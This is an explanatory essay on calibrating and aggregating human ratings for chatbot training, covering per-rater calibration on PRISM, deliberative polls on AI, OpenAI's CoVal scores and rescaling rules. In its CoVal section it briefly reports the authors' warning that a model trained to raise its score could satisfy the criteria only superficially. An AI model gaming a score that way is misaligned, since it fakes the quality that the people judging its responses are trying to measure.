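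PEBS is therefore unsuitable for someone who likes blunt responses when the shared model favors tactful ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) instead proposes a model that learns several features of responses and combines them differently for each person, which can reverse the order in which it ranks the responses. How much people gain from such personal models is uncertain. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to try chatbots trained on their earlier feedback. Participants liked a chatbot adapted to their own preferences only slightly more than one trained on everyone's.

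Calibration still matters for training methods that use the size of the rewards. If slopes are scaled to average 1, calibrating to a rater with a slope of 2 doubles the difference in reward between two responses. A difference of 1 becomes 2, which raises the higher-scoring response's chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model from 73% to 88%.

On PRISM, PEBS lowered the average Bradley–Terry loss, which is higher when the model gives people's actual choices a lower probability, by 5.7%. The loss on a typical pair hardly changed, and Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But offsets cancel when one person compares two responses, so the gain should come from the slopes. The offsets, which help most in predicting ratings, are therefore of little use for training on pairs. They could matter more for PPO, which uses scores of individual responses. In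 a PPO experiment, training on uncorrected rewards broke down once the chatbot had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training on calibrated rewards did not.

Raj also used the calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on those labels with DPO. The new models were more accurate at predicting the preferences of people outside the training data, by 8.8 percentage points with Llama-3-8B in a single run and by an average of 12.9 points with Mistral-7B over seven runs. The proof doesn't cover this procedure, because retraining changes the reward function itself.

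However, the proof casts doubt on how much of this gain comes from calibration. If one person rated both responses in a pair, the calibrated and uncalibrated scores pick the same winner and would produce the same new label. The gain may come mainly from replacing people's noisy choices with the shared model's more consistent ones, which would also overwrite sincere minority preferences. Relabelling with uncalibrated scores would test this.

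### Scale habits or opinions?

PEBS can predict a person's low ratings without showing whether they rate harshly or dislike chatbots, because a low offset improves the prediction in both cases. The difference matters if a developer inverts the line, subtracting the offset and dividing by the slope, to make ratings comparable between people. Benjamin and colleagues did something similar with calibration questions, but those had the same true answer for everyone. PEBS fits its lines to people's opinions of chatbot responses, so inverting them would remove a person's dislike of chatbots along with their harshness.

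A rough comparison suggests that PRISM offsets reflect both scale habits and differences in approval. Offsets had a standard deviation of about 8 points in Benjamin and colleagues' American sample and nearly 11 in PRISM. If scale habits vary equally in the two groups, they account for about 55% of the variance in PRISM offsets. The rest would come from differences in approval and in the responses people saw, since PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and no two of them rated the same material.

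Slopes are even more ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a multiplier on the reward, similar to a slope, and interprets a high value as a sign that their choices closely follow the shared ranking. A shallow slope can therefore mean that someone uses little of the scale, answers carelessly or wants something different from what the reward model measures. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If the reward model mostly rewards information, the second annotator will have a shallow slope even if they use the whole scale consistently.

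Raj concludes that slopes in PRISM mostly reflect differences in values, because the variation between people was 15.6 times as large as the variation from rating noise. This ratio shows that the differences are not due to chance, but it's weaker evidence that they come from values, since people's habits of using a narrow or wide part of the scale are stable too. If Raj is right, though, dividing by the slope would treat disagreement with the majority as a difference in scale use.

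### Do countries explain the differences?

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency explained people's fitted offsets and slopes. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Region had no clear effect, which is good evidence against adjusting a person's ratings based on where they live.

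It is weaker evidence about national averages. If the difference between two equal-sized groups accounts for 1.8% of the variation, their averages differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 3 points on the PRISM scale. We can infer almost nothing about an individual from such a gap, but it could affect a close comparison between countries.

The sample may also hide national differences in how people use rating scales. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English speakers through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and most of their regions contain few countries. People who join English-language online studies may use scales more similarly to one another than their compatriots do.

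Other datasets also suggest that individual differences matter more than demographic ones. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed ratings of offensive and hateful language with a model that gave each annotator a separate offset. In two of their four datasets, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of those two had found such effects, possibly because it lacked separate offsets. In D3CODE, a dataset covering several countries, nationality mattered mainly in combination with other factors. For example, annotators from Egypt reacted differently to longer comments, and a single correction for the whole country would not remove that difference. However, the statistical method pushes small effects toward zero, so it could have missed modest differences in the countries' overall rating levels.

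Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about demographics in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They predicted each annotator's judgments of hate speech from the text and a combination of traits such as age, education, race and politics. Their best model scored 0.725 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, while a model that learned each annotator's labels separately without these traits scored 0.608.

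Combining traits may work partly because it identifies individuals. The dataset had only about 2,300 annotators, and nearly all of them appeared in both the training and test data. A detailed enough profile may fit just one person, so the model could learn that person's rating habits and appear to have learned something about a group. Testing on new annotators would distinguish individual habits from group patterns.

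### Raters pulled toward the average

PEBS gave worse predictions than the common line for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters, or 28.1%. These raters are probably not mainly those with the most unusual rating habits. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated offset, calculated from Raj's variances, for two people with six ratings each.

| True offset | Common line | PEBS | Own line |
|---|---|---|---|
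| Equal to the average | 0 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 30 points above the average | 30 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

The common line is already right for the average person, so adjusting to six noisy ratings can only make the estimate less accurate. For the unusual person, PEBS is much more accurate than the common line, but less accurate than an estimate based only on their own ratings. With six ratings, PEBS is less accurate than that estimate for anyone whose real offset is more than about 18 points from the average.

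The errors do not average out when a whole group differs from the overall average. Suppose the real offsets in one country average 15 points above the overall average, and each participant there gives six ratings. PEBS would underestimate their offsets by about 6.6 points on average. Recruiting more people from the country would hardly help, because the method would pull all their estimates in the same direction. With 49 ratings per participant, the average error would be only 1.3 points.

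Raj warns that people from under-represented groups may also have given fewer ratings, in which case PEBS pulls them hardest toward the majority. The paper recommends checking the results for minority raters when a decision depends on extreme views. A developer could also pull people toward their own country's average, but with 20 participants giving six ratings each, that average would have a standard error of about 3 points.

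### Using scores without a model of each rater

PEBS assumes that each rater's scores follow a straight line. Wang and Shah's method chooses between two papers randomly assigned to two reviewers, and assumes only that each reviewer's scores rise with the paper's quality.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the worse one 7, while a strict reviewer would give them 3 and 2. Always picking the higher score means always picking the lenient reviewer's paper, which is right half the time. Wang and Shah's rule instead picks the higher-scored paper with this probability:

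probability = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

| Lenient reviewer's paper | Scores | Gap | Chance of picking the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one | 9 and 2 | 7 | 94% |
| The worse one | 7 and 3 | 4 | 10% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right about 52% of the time. The proof uses the fact that the two reviewers' scores for the better paper always add up to more than their scores for the worse one (here, 9 + 3 > 7 + 2). Rearranging gives 9 − 2 > 7 − 3, so the lenient reviewer's paper leads by more when it is the better one. The same steps work for any scores that rise with quality.

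The element of chance is necessary. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats a coin toss for every possible pair of reviewers. With more reviewers, comparing average scores doesn't guarantee an advantage either, because one reviewer with a large enough bias can decide the result. But chance makes the rule less accurate when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, the random rule was right a little over 60% of the time, whereas picking the higher score would always be right. With one biased reviewer, the random rule was right about 55% of the time.

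*Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) shows when scores can reveal papers' true quality almost perfectly, under the stronger assumptions that each reviewer's scores are a linear function of quality and contain no noise. Chatbot ratings are far too noisy for this. PRISM participants also rated different responses, so PEBS has to use the reward model's scores, with any mistakes they contain, as a common reference.

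Rankings can still be the better choice if they are quicker to collect. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review, accepts Wang and Shah's theorem but recommends having reviewers sort short summaries of papers. Sorting ten takes about an hour, or six minutes each, while scoring one takes about 15 minutes, so a paper can be included in 20 sorts for the reviewer time needed to score it eight times. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind. They note that people who spend little time on each item may give scores that contradict their own rankings, which could easily happen when someone rates dozens of chatbot responses in one session.

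## Deliberative polls on AI: ratings before and after discussion

People in a deliberative poll have far more time to think than someone who rates dozens of responses in one session. They answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss a list of proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again, so researchers get two ratings of each proposal from each person. If the second rating is lower, the person may like the proposal less, but they may also now use the scale or understand the proposal differently.

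### The forums

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab developed deliberative polling and has run more than 150 polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a project that uses the results to judge how chatbots influence people. Meta works with the lab on a series called Community Forums. Participants meet by video in groups of 8 to 10, according to Meta. The video platform manages the speaking queue and encourages quiet members to talk.

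| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How personal and proactive AI agents should be |
| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | What AI agents should be allowed to do |

The 2024 forum covered 19 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers about them to having a default setting. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* found that approval for letting users select and update their data settings rose by 17.9%, the largest increase in India.

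The 2025 forum was the first to involve several companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and became more open to medical or financial uses if the user had to approve the final action.

### Scales, missing answers and weights

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) give detailed results for the 2023 forum in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group that would answer both surveys without joining the discussions. In the end, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

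The forum covered 38 proposals. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of the discussions, participants answered the opinion questions with a whole number from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion". Chang and colleagues publish the average rating of most proposals and the shares of people who opposed the proposal, were in the middle, favored it or did not know. Some questions used "disagree" and "agree" instead of "oppose" and "favor", and each country's labels were in its own language, which creates translation problems.

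The "do not know" answers matter because many people formed an opinion during the event. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots meant for information should give predictable answers rose from 63.2% to 75.0%, while the share who did not know fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Among people with an opinion, agreement rose only from 73.6% to 77.2%. Most of the 12-point increase therefore reflects the drop in "do not know" answers. A developer who used only people with a rating in both surveys would leave out everyone who formed an opinion at the event.

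YouGov weighted the answers separately for participants and controls in each country. It used raking, which repeatedly adjusts how much each person counts until the sample matches the population on age, gender and education. Weighting doesn't change anyone's ratings, so it doesn't correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. It also can't make the participants typical in ways YouGov didn't measure. Only 9.4% of the people interviewed took part in the discussions, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

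### Four deliberations, one ranking

Chang and colleagues call the 2023 event "four independent deliberations" because YouGov recruited each country's sample separately. Participants deliberated only with people from their own country. The design is therefore better suited to measuring change within a country than to comparing countries.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the US. The published tables of control-group changes cover the proposals but not this question, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the event.

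Brazil was about 28 points ahead of the US before the discussions and 27 points ahead afterwards. The stability of this gap is not evidence that it reflects opinion, because a habit of giving high ratings would also persist through a weekend of discussion. Brazilians gave fairly high ratings to two conflicting proposals, personalizing chatbots with users' online activity (7.0) and giving standardized responses that ignore it (6.2), while Germans gave them 4.0 and 5.8. The Brazilian ratings could be partly due to acquiescence.

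A report on AI glasses and other wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) compares nine countries from three years of forums. Nigeria and Turkey were the most optimistic, at 88.7% and 87.8% after deliberation, and the US was the most pessimistic, at 47.2% in 2025. The figures combine three questions, on everyday life, work and personal life, but the forums covered chatbots in the first year, agents in the second and wearables in the third. Spending a weekend discussing the benefits and risks of AI glasses may affect the answers differently from discussing chatbots.

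### Subtracting the control group's change

The next table shows average ratings of four proposals from the 2023 forum, before and after the event.

| Proposal | Group | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | Participants | 5.08 → 4.02 | 4.14 → 3.23 | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.11 → 4.15 |
| | Controls | 5.75 → 5.85 | 4.43 → 3.98 | 5.07 → 4.85 | 5.14 → 4.77 |
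| Use them if the user is informed | Participants | 7.88 → 7.76 | 7.35 → 7.10 | 7.17 → 7.67 | 6.87 → 6.96 |
| | Controls | 7.57 → 7.40 | 6.85 → 6.99 | 7.22 → 6.82 | 7.18 → 7.27 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | Participants | 7.95 → 8.27 | 7.60 → 7.84 | 7.32 → 8.15 | 6.98 → 7.50 |
| | Controls | 7.75 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.40 | 7.33 → 7.17 | 7.49 → 7.50 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user | Participants | 3.94 → 3.32 | 2.76 → 2.07 | 3.20 → 2.78 | 3.30 → 2.76 |
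| | Controls | 4.50 → 4.41 | 3.53 → 3.02 | 3.80 → 3.61 | 3.70 → 3.58 |

The controls' ratings changed too, although they had not joined the discussions. News stories, random error or simply answering the survey a second time could explain this. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the controls' change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

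For the first proposal in Brazil, this gives (4.02 − 5.08) − (5.85 − 5.75) = −1.06 − 0.10 = −1.16. Chang and colleagues report −1.148, and the discrepancy comes from rounding. Their results for the four proposals are below, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, user not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
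| Past conversations, user informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
| Past conversations, user informed and can delete | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Humanlike, user not informed | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |

German participants lowered their rating of undisclosed humanlike chatbots by 0.69 points, more than participants in any other country. But German controls lowered theirs by 0.50 points, so the event seems to have caused little of the fall.

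The results for the second proposal show why each country should be analyzed separately. Broxmeyer (2024) wrote in Meta's announcement of the results, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, that agreement with using past conversations when people are informed "rose as a result of the deliberations". In the Stanford figures, the share in favor fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. It rose in the US, but the average rating there rose no more than it did among the controls. Only Spain shows a clear effect, and almost half of it comes from a fall among the Spanish controls.

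Chang and colleagues tested 36 items in four countries and found 30 significant effects. At a 5% threshold, about 7 of the 144 tests would be significant by chance, so some of the smaller effects are probably not real.

The calculation assumes that without the event, participants' ratings would have changed as much as the controls' did. This may not hold, because about 39% of invited participants completed the process, compared with 74% of controls, and people willing to give up a weekend may follow AI news more closely. A chance difference between the groups at the start can also distort the estimate. The largest German effect, +1.01, was for taking information mainly from the user's national organizations. Participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80 while controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49, which left the groups 0.31 apart. If part of the initial gap was random error, the groups would have moved toward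 each other without any discussion. That can't explain the Brazilian result on undisclosed use of past conversations, where the gap grew from 0.67 to 1.83 points.

Subtracting one rating from another also cancels a person's offset, as long as the offset is the same in both surveys, but it doesn't cancel their slope. If Brazilians spread their ratings more widely than Germans do, the same change of opinion looks bigger in Brazil. The Brazilian effect on the first proposal is 2.5 times the German one. National slopes probably don't differ that much, but chance could explain some of the gap because the German estimate is imprecise.

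### Three meanings of a changed rating

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied organizational change programs, distinguished three kinds of change in people's ratings. In alpha change, the person's opinion changes while the scale keeps its meaning. In beta change, the opinion stays the same but the person recalibrates the scale, so that a 5 now expresses what a 7 did before. In gamma change, the person comes to understand the question differently. Health researchers call beta and gamma change "response shift", because patients often judge their health by new standards after an illness.

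Any of three changes could have lowered the Brazilian rating of undisclosed memory from 5.08 to 4.02. Participants may have become more opposed to it. Hearing others' strong objections may have led them to give the same mild doubts a lower number. Or they may have first pictured a chatbot remembering their name and later a company storing years of private conversations.

Participants' understanding plausibly changed, because they learned a lot. The share who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact) rose by 15.6 to 20.5 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the US. Broxmeyer writes that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%", but Chang and colleagues report 20.5 points as the largest gain on a factual question.

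The pattern across proposals is some evidence against simple recalibration. If Brazilians had merely become stricter, their ratings of all three memory proposals should have fallen, but the rating of the version with deletion rose. If they had only begun to use more of the scale, all the gaps between proposals should have grown by the same factor. The gap between the first two grew by a third, from 2.80 to 3.74, while the gap between the second and third grew from 0.07 to 0.51. The second gap also grew by a larger factor in the other three countries. Because that gap started out small, random error makes the factor uncertain, but participants probably did come to care more about being able to delete their data. It is harder to tell whether they formed a new opinion or gained a new understanding of what chatbots store.

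### What controls and retrospective ratings can separate

Comparison with a control group can remove changes that would have happened anyway, including any recalibration caused by answering the same survey twice. It can't separate the three kinds of change when the event itself causes them, because the controls never took part. Chang and colleagues attribute the significant effects to shifts in opinion. The comparison supports attributing the effects to the event, but it doesn't show that they are all changes of opinion.

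Retrospective ratings can help with this. After the event, researchers ask people to rate the proposal as they feel now and as they felt before the event. Because people give both ratings at the same time, they presumably use the scale the same way for both. The table shows two invented participants whose ordinary ratings are identical.

| | Person E | Person F |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the event | 5 | 5 |
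| Rating after the event | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier opinion, as rated after the event | 5 | 3 |
| Change of opinion (second row − third row) | −2 | 0 |
| Recalibration (third row − first row) | 0 | −2 |

Person E turned against the proposal. Person F thinks the same as before but now expresses that opinion with a 3.

People asked afterwards to rate their earlier opinions may not remember what they thought, and those who enjoyed the event may exaggerate how much it changed them. Participants in all four countries rated the 2023 event at least 8 out of 10, so exaggeration could be a real problem. Retrospective ratings also don't identify gamma change well, because people judge their old opinion using their new understanding. A more direct check would be to ask people what they think a proposal would involve, both before and after the discussion.

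Showing people their earlier answers might help them use the scale consistently, but it would also encourage them to repeat the old number. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) notes that participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, answered the second survey without seeing their first answers. Instead of showing earlier answers, organizers could add an anchoring vignette, a fixed case that everyone rates, to both surveys. If people rate it lower the second time, and the discussions did not touch on it, they have probably changed how they use the scale.

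### Standardizing the two surveys

Z-scores can erase the effect of deliberation, depending on which ratings are used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. For example, if three people each lower their rating of a proposal by 2 points, their z-scores stay the same when the mean and standard deviation are calculated across the three of them separately before and after discussion.

| Person | Ratings | Z-scores, each survey separately | Z-scores, both surveys together |
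|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 2 | −1.22 → −1.22 | −0.52 → −1.57 |
| Second | 6 → 4 | 0 → 0 | +0.52 → −0.52 |
| Third | 8 → 6 | +1.22 → +1.22 | +1.57 → +0.52 |

Standardizing each survey separately makes it look as if nobody changed, because it subtracts a mean of 6 from the first ratings and a mean of 4 from the second. Using one mean and one standard deviation for both surveys shows everyone falling by 1.04 standard deviations. This joint method keeps the shift whatever its cause, so if all three people had only changed how they use the scale, it would keep an error that separate standardization removes.

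When there is a control group, the result also depends on which people are standardized together. If a researcher standardizes participants and controls separately in each survey, all four averages become zero, and so does the difference-in-differences. If the researcher standardizes both groups together in each survey, the same mean is subtracted from both and cancels out. The result can still be slightly off because each survey has its own standard deviation. When opinions converge, the second standard deviation is smaller, so a gap between the groups that hasn't changed in points appears to have grown. Using one standard deviation for both surveys avoids this.

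The same problem affects comparisons between years. Before deliberation, 49.8% of American participants in 2023 thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 38.2% in 2025. The two forums had different participants and topics, so some of the fall may not reflect a change in opinion. But standardizing each year's answers separately would remove the fall entirely.

### Turning the ratings into preference data

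To train a model on these ratings, a developer first has to turn the proposals into examples of behavior, such as one response in which a chatbot uses an old conversation without telling the user and another in which it tells them. The developer could then derive preferences from the ratings in at least three ways.

The first way to turn these ratings into preferences is to rank the proposals within each person's survey. Someone who rates undisclosed memory 4 and disclosed memory 8 prefers disclosed memory, and any tendency they have to rate everything high or low cancels out. This assumes that the proposals are alternatives to each other, as the three memory proposals are. A higher rating for citing the World Health Organization than for humanlike chatbots doesn't show which of two responses a model should give.

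Converting ratings into preference pairs loses much of what deliberation changed. In all four countries, the average ratings put the three memory proposals in the same order before and after the event, with deletable history first and undisclosed use last. The gap between first and last grew from 2.87 to 4.25 points in Brazil and from 1.87 to 3.35 in the US, but a participant who ranked the proposals the same way both times produces identical pairs. The pairs would differ only for people who changed their order, broke a tie or formed a new opinion.

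A developer could also use only the ratings from after the event, assuming that informed opinions are a better guide than first reactions. Chang and colleagues give a reason to include opinions that didn't change: people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. Using only the later ratings also makes recalibration between the surveys irrelevant and leaves fewer missing answers, but people and countries still differ in how they use the scale. Most users of a chatbot will not have read the briefing or talked to the experts, so they may disagree with a model trained on the opinions of people who have. People in the same discussion group also influence one another, so 400 participants provide less independent evidence than 400 people surveyed separately would.

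The third way derives preferences from the change in ratings. The response that fits a person's later rating is marked as preferred, and the one that fits the earlier rating is marked as rejected. This assumes that the person's opinion really changed, and for the better. *DeliberationBench* applies a similar idea to evaluation, using 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls on democratic reform, climate and energy, and human–AI interaction. Its premise, set out in Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, is that an AI system should influence a user's views in roughly the way a deliberative poll would. If part of the measured change is recalibration, a chatbot would score well for getting people to use the scale differently.

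Changes in a single participant's ratings would make poor training data. If ratings of proposals are as noisy as the answers in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, the random error in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points on a 0–10 scale, while most average changes in the forum were smaller than 1 point. Averaging over Brazil's 336 participants reduces the random error to roughly 0.1, so the average change for a whole country is much more useful. A developer should also first subtract the change in the control group's ratings. Otherwise, the German ratings of undisclosed humanlike chatbots would mostly train the model on a shift that also happened without discussion.

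No forum's ratings are publicly known to have been used to train a model. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) states that developers give AI models "values" to guide them and that these should reflect viewpoints from across society. That could describe training, but the uses Meta has since reported are product decisions. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists notifications about AI activity, the company's approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style for AI agents. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations when users know about it, which between 74% and 84% of participants in each country favored after deliberating.

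## OpenAI's CoVal: how rescaling decides whose judgments weigh more

CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, contains ratings that researchers can use to score individual chatbot responses, whereas deliberative polls record what people think of general proposals. How researchers combine the ratings therefore affects which responses score well. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Each person saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each. They then rated six criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides, from −10 to +10. A positive rating means a response should meet the criterion, a negative rating means it should not, and the size shows how much the person cares. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

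OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company first compared the same participants' rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI then adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. They used it to compare five models from the GPT-5 family, and warn that a model trained to raise its CoVal score could learn to satisfy the criteria superficially.

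### From ratings to a score

After removing unclear and irrelevant criteria, Hitzig and colleagues kept about 15,000 of them for 986 prompts. In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that a response meets adds to its score:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

score = sum of contributions ÷ highest attainable sum

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight grows slowly, so sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. The table applies the rule to three invented criteria.

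| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites evidence | 16 | +6 | +12 |
| Takes a side | 16 | −2 | −4 |
| Explains the history of the idea | 1 | +10 | +10 |

A response that cites evidence and explains the history without taking a side gets the highest attainable sum, 22. A response that cites evidence but takes a side gets 8 ÷ 22 = 0.36. One that only explains the history gets 10 ÷ 22 = 0.45, although only one person asked for the history.

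### Who gains influence

Hitzig and colleagues don't mention rescaling each participant's ratings. Without it, people who use larger numbers have more influence. On average, about 17 people answered each prompt. If four of them rate a criterion +10 and the other 13 rate it −3, the mean is just above zero, so responses score higher for meeting a criterion that most people oppose. If each person's ratings were first divided by the typical size of that person's ratings, say 10 for the four and 3 for the 13, the ratings would become +1 and −1, and the mean would be clearly negative.

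Participants also gain influence by writing criteria. They never saw one another's criteria, so only the author rated each one. When one of 16 raters raises their rating of a shared criterion by a point, its contribution rises by 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125. When an author does the same for their own criterion, its contribution rises by a full point, eight times as much. A prompt has 15.4 criteria on average, so even if all six shared ones survived the cleaning, more than half of the list comes from single authors.

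Several people may also write nearly the same criterion. For the question about a universal basic income, four of the 13 published criteria ask for evidence or examples from places that have tried one. If four people each write such a criterion and rate it +10, they contribute 40 points in total, compared with 14 if they had all rated one shared criterion +10.

Multiplying the mean by the number of raters, instead of by the fourth root of that number, would give every rating point the same effect. But it would make the criteria that participants wrote nearly irrelevant, even though a criterion with one rater may have wide support among people who never had the chance to rate it. Asking a second group of participants to rate those criteria would be a better solution.

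A shorter version of the dataset, CoVal-core, avoids some of these problems. Hitzig and colleagues used a language model to help them merge similar criteria and select, for each prompt, up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. The selected criteria count equally, but the ratings still affect which ones are selected, and the researchers acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views among participants.

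CoVal does normalize by prompt, dividing each prompt's score by the highest attainable sum. This puts every prompt on the same scale, so prompts count about equally in a model's average score even if participants cared much more about some than others.

### How well the scores match people's rankings

In a later test, 982 people, including 685 from the original study, ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. One response was the original crowd's favorite. Another was the same response rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and the third was a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. When a participant preferred one response to another, the preferred response had the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

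The second figure is higher partly because no single score can match everyone's choices when participants disagree. If 65% of participants prefer one response, even a perfect score can match only 65% of their individual choices, though it can always match the group's overall ranking.

Hitzig and colleagues computed the crowd's order by averaging the positions that people gave each response, which weights every participant equally. CoVal-core and the full version both matched this order on 76% of pairs, even though CoVal-core's scoring ignores the size of the ratings. The exact weights seem to have mattered little in this test once the criteria were chosen. But the test may be too easy to show their effect, because one of the three responses had been rewritten to meet the criteria. On the original four responses, the full version matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on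 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

The public files link each rating to an anonymous code for the rater, so researchers could rescale each person's ratings, recompute the scores and check whether the new scores match people's rankings better.

### Dividing by the spread changes the weights

The effect of rescaling is easiest to see with ratings of whole responses. Suppose everyone rates the same responses and a developer adds up their z-scores. For each response, the total is:

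sum of z-scores = sum of (rating ÷ person's standard deviation) − constant

The constant comes from the people's means and is the same for every response, so it can't affect the order of the responses. The rest is a sum of the raw ratings, each weighted by 1 divided by that person's standard deviation. Z-scoring therefore gives more weight to people whose ratings are close together.

In the next table, two people slightly prefer a brief response to a detailed one, while a third person strongly prefers the detailed one.

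| | Brief | Balanced | Detailed | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two people | 95 | 90 | 85 | 4.1 | 0.245 |
| Third person | 20 | 40 | 60 | 16.3 | 0.061 |
| Sum of raw ratings | 210 | 220 | 230 | | |
| Sum of z-scores | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | | |

The detailed response wins on raw ratings, but the brief one wins after z-scoring. When the raw ratings are added, the third person's 40-point preference for the detailed response outweighs the other two people's 10-point preferences for the brief one. Z-scoring weights each of those two people's ratings four times as heavily as the third person's, so all three preferences become equally strong and the majority wins.

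The z-scores give the better answer if the third person merely stretches the scale, as Raj notes some annotators do. But a gap this large probably includes some real difference in feeling, because in Benjamin and colleagues' American sample, only people near opposite ends of the usual range of slopes differed by a factor of four.

The weights can become extreme. Someone who rates the responses 91, 90 and 89 gets 20 times the weight of the third person, although they may hardly care which response wins. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) warns of a similar problem in training AI agents for mobile devices. Dividing each part of a reward by its own standard deviation changes how much that part counts and can change which attempt at a task ranks highest. The paper's method keeps the combined reward and, in one stage of training, sets a minimum for the divisor so that tiny differences don't become large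 ones.

A developer could set a similar minimum for people. In the example, the brief response still wins with a minimum standard deviation of 5 points, but the detailed one wins with a minimum of 10. The minimum limits the influence of people who are nearly indifferent, so choosing it is another decision about whose preferences count.

CoVal's ratings need a calculation that preserves their signs, because the sign shows whether a person wants responses to meet a criterion or avoid it. If someone rates three criteria +9, +8 and +4, subtracting their mean of 7 turns the +4 into −3, as if they wanted responses to avoid that criterion. Dividing each person's ratings by their typical size, without subtracting the mean, keeps the signs and evens out influence across people, but it doesn't correct for a habit of giving positive ratings.

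### Three versions of an equal say

Giving participants equal influence can mean rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range, rescaling them to the same variance, or using only each person's ranking. These three rules sometimes pick different winners.

The equal-range rule, which economists call relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice. Arrow required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens relax this so that the strength of people's preferences can count. Their proof concerns preferences over lotteries, which reveal how much risk people would accept to get what they want, so it supports rescaling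 survey ratings only if the ratings measure that too.

A practical argument for the rule is that normalization stops people from outweighing others by reporting extremely high numbers, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out.

But stretching makes the strength of a preference depend on what else people rate. Suppose one person gives a brief response 60 and a balanced one 50, while another gives them 50 and 60. The two responses tie. Now the developer adds a rude response, which the first person rates 0 and the second rates 40. After stretching, the first person's preference for the brief response shrinks to 0.17, because it is small next to their dislike of rudeness, while the second person's preference for the balanced response is 0.5. The balanced response now wins because the developer added a response that both people rated lowest. Scaling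 to equal variance has the same weakness, so a developer can affect people's influence by choosing which responses to show.

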